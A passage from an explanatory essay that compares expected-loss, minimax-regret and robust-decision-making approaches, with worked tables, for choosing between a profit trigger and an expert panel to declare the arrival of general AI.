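Combining triggers also helps less if they tend to fail together, as they may if profits are part of the evidence that convinces the panel. Suppose the panel misses 10% of the time in world 1 but 60% of the time in world 2. Under the first designer's probabilities and the original costs, its overall miss rate is still 30% and its expected loss still 1.5. But letting either trigger fire now has an expected loss of 1.4 instead of 0.8, which removes nearly all of its advantage over the panel alone. Designers should therefore ask whether the panel would recognise general AI that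 had not produced large profits.

### Minimax regret

Unlike the two designers, someone unwilling to give probabilities can use minimax regret. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best option in the same world. The designer finds each option's largest regret and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The table uses the original costs and counts the panel's 30% miss rate as an average loss of 3 whenever general AI arrives.

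| Option | Regret in world 1 | Regret in world 2 | Regret in world 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit trigger | 0 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Panel | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Either one | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In world 2, for instance, the profit trigger loses 10 and the best option loses 3, so its regret is 7. The rule selects the either-trigger option, which lets either trigger fire. With the costs swapped, the largest regrets are 10 for the profit trigger, 0.6 for the panel and 10 for the either-trigger option, so the rule selects the panel. Minimizing expected loss leads to the same choices.

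The rules can also disagree, because minimax regret ignores how likely each world is. With the swapped costs, it would select the panel even if world 3 had a one in a million chance and world 1 an even chance, whereas expected loss would favour letting either trigger fire. Minimax regret also depends on which options are available. With the original costs, adding the option of paying at once, whatever happens, lowers the best possible loss in world 2 from 3 to 0. The largest regret for "either one" then rises from 2 to 3, equal to the panel's, although neither option has changed. Minimax regret would now select paying at once, whose largest regret is 2.

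### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, developed at RAND by Robert Lempert and others, is a more flexible approach. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert 2019) describes how analysts use computers to test a plan against many possible futures, aiming to improve the decision instead of the prediction. The method is meant for deep uncertainty, which Lempert defines as when the parties do not know, or do not agree on, how likely different futures are or how actions lead to consequences. A trigger for general AI involves both kinds of uncertainty.

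Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) explain the method in *Tough enough?* through a study of climate policy by Robalino and Lempert. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. They built a model of the economy, set plausible ranges for its uncertain quantities, and selected 1,611 combinations of values to represent possible futures. They then identified the five quantities that mattered most to the decision and measured each policy's regret as those quantities varied. The combination could outperform the tax alone if people had different preferences and either the technology became more productive as its use spread or people learned about it by adopting it. Finally, they searched the wider range of possibilities for cases that contradicted the recommendation.

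A small version for the choice of trigger fits on a sheet of paper. It varies three assumptions, with three values for each. The panel could miss 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. World 3 could be one twentieth as likely as world 1, a third as likely, or equally likely. A miss could be five times as bad as a false trigger, equally bad, or a fifth as bad. Together, these combinations give 27 futures.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false trigger | Futures in which "either one" beats the panel |
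|---|---|
| Five times as much | 8 of 9 |
| The same | 4 of 9 |
| One fifth as much | 2 of 9 |

When a miss is five times as bad as a false trigger, accepting either trigger is the worse rule only if the panel is very reliable and false windfalls are as likely as real ones. A designer can discuss that exception with experts on markets and on AI evaluation without needing a precise probability for every world.

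Searching for counterexamples is just as useful. These calculations assume that the panel never declares general AI by mistake. Suppose it does so in 10% of cases where general AI has not arrived. With the swapped costs and the second designer's probabilities, the panel's expected loss rises from 0.33 to 0.78, and the profit trigger becomes the best option, with an expected loss of 0.6. The designer could then improve the panel, for instance by limiting how often a company may ask it for a declaration, and repeat the analysis.

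Mogensen and Thorstad raise several doubts about the method. Lempert and his colleagues call a strategy robust if it has small regret over a wide range of plausible futures, but they do not appear to explain how small the regret must be, so presumably the decision-maker has to choose. If a miss means a loss of 10, a company and a charity could reasonably disagree about whether a regret of 2 is acceptable.

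Mogensen and Thorstad also ask whether the method's appeal depends on probabilities that it claims to avoid. Counting futures, as in the table above, treats them all as equally likely. Suppose the designer rules out the nine futures in which world 3 is one twentieth as common as world 1. When the two errors are equally bad, "either one" then beats the panel in one future out of six, down from four out of nine. The conditions under which each option wins have not changed, so they are a safer guide than the count.

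Lempert and his colleagues accept that experience must show whether robust decision making leads to better decisions, but Mogensen and Thorstad consider the method too new to have a suitable track record. Planners could build one from recurring decisions whose outcomes eventually become known. They would still have to argue that success with those decisions carries over to a one-time trigger.
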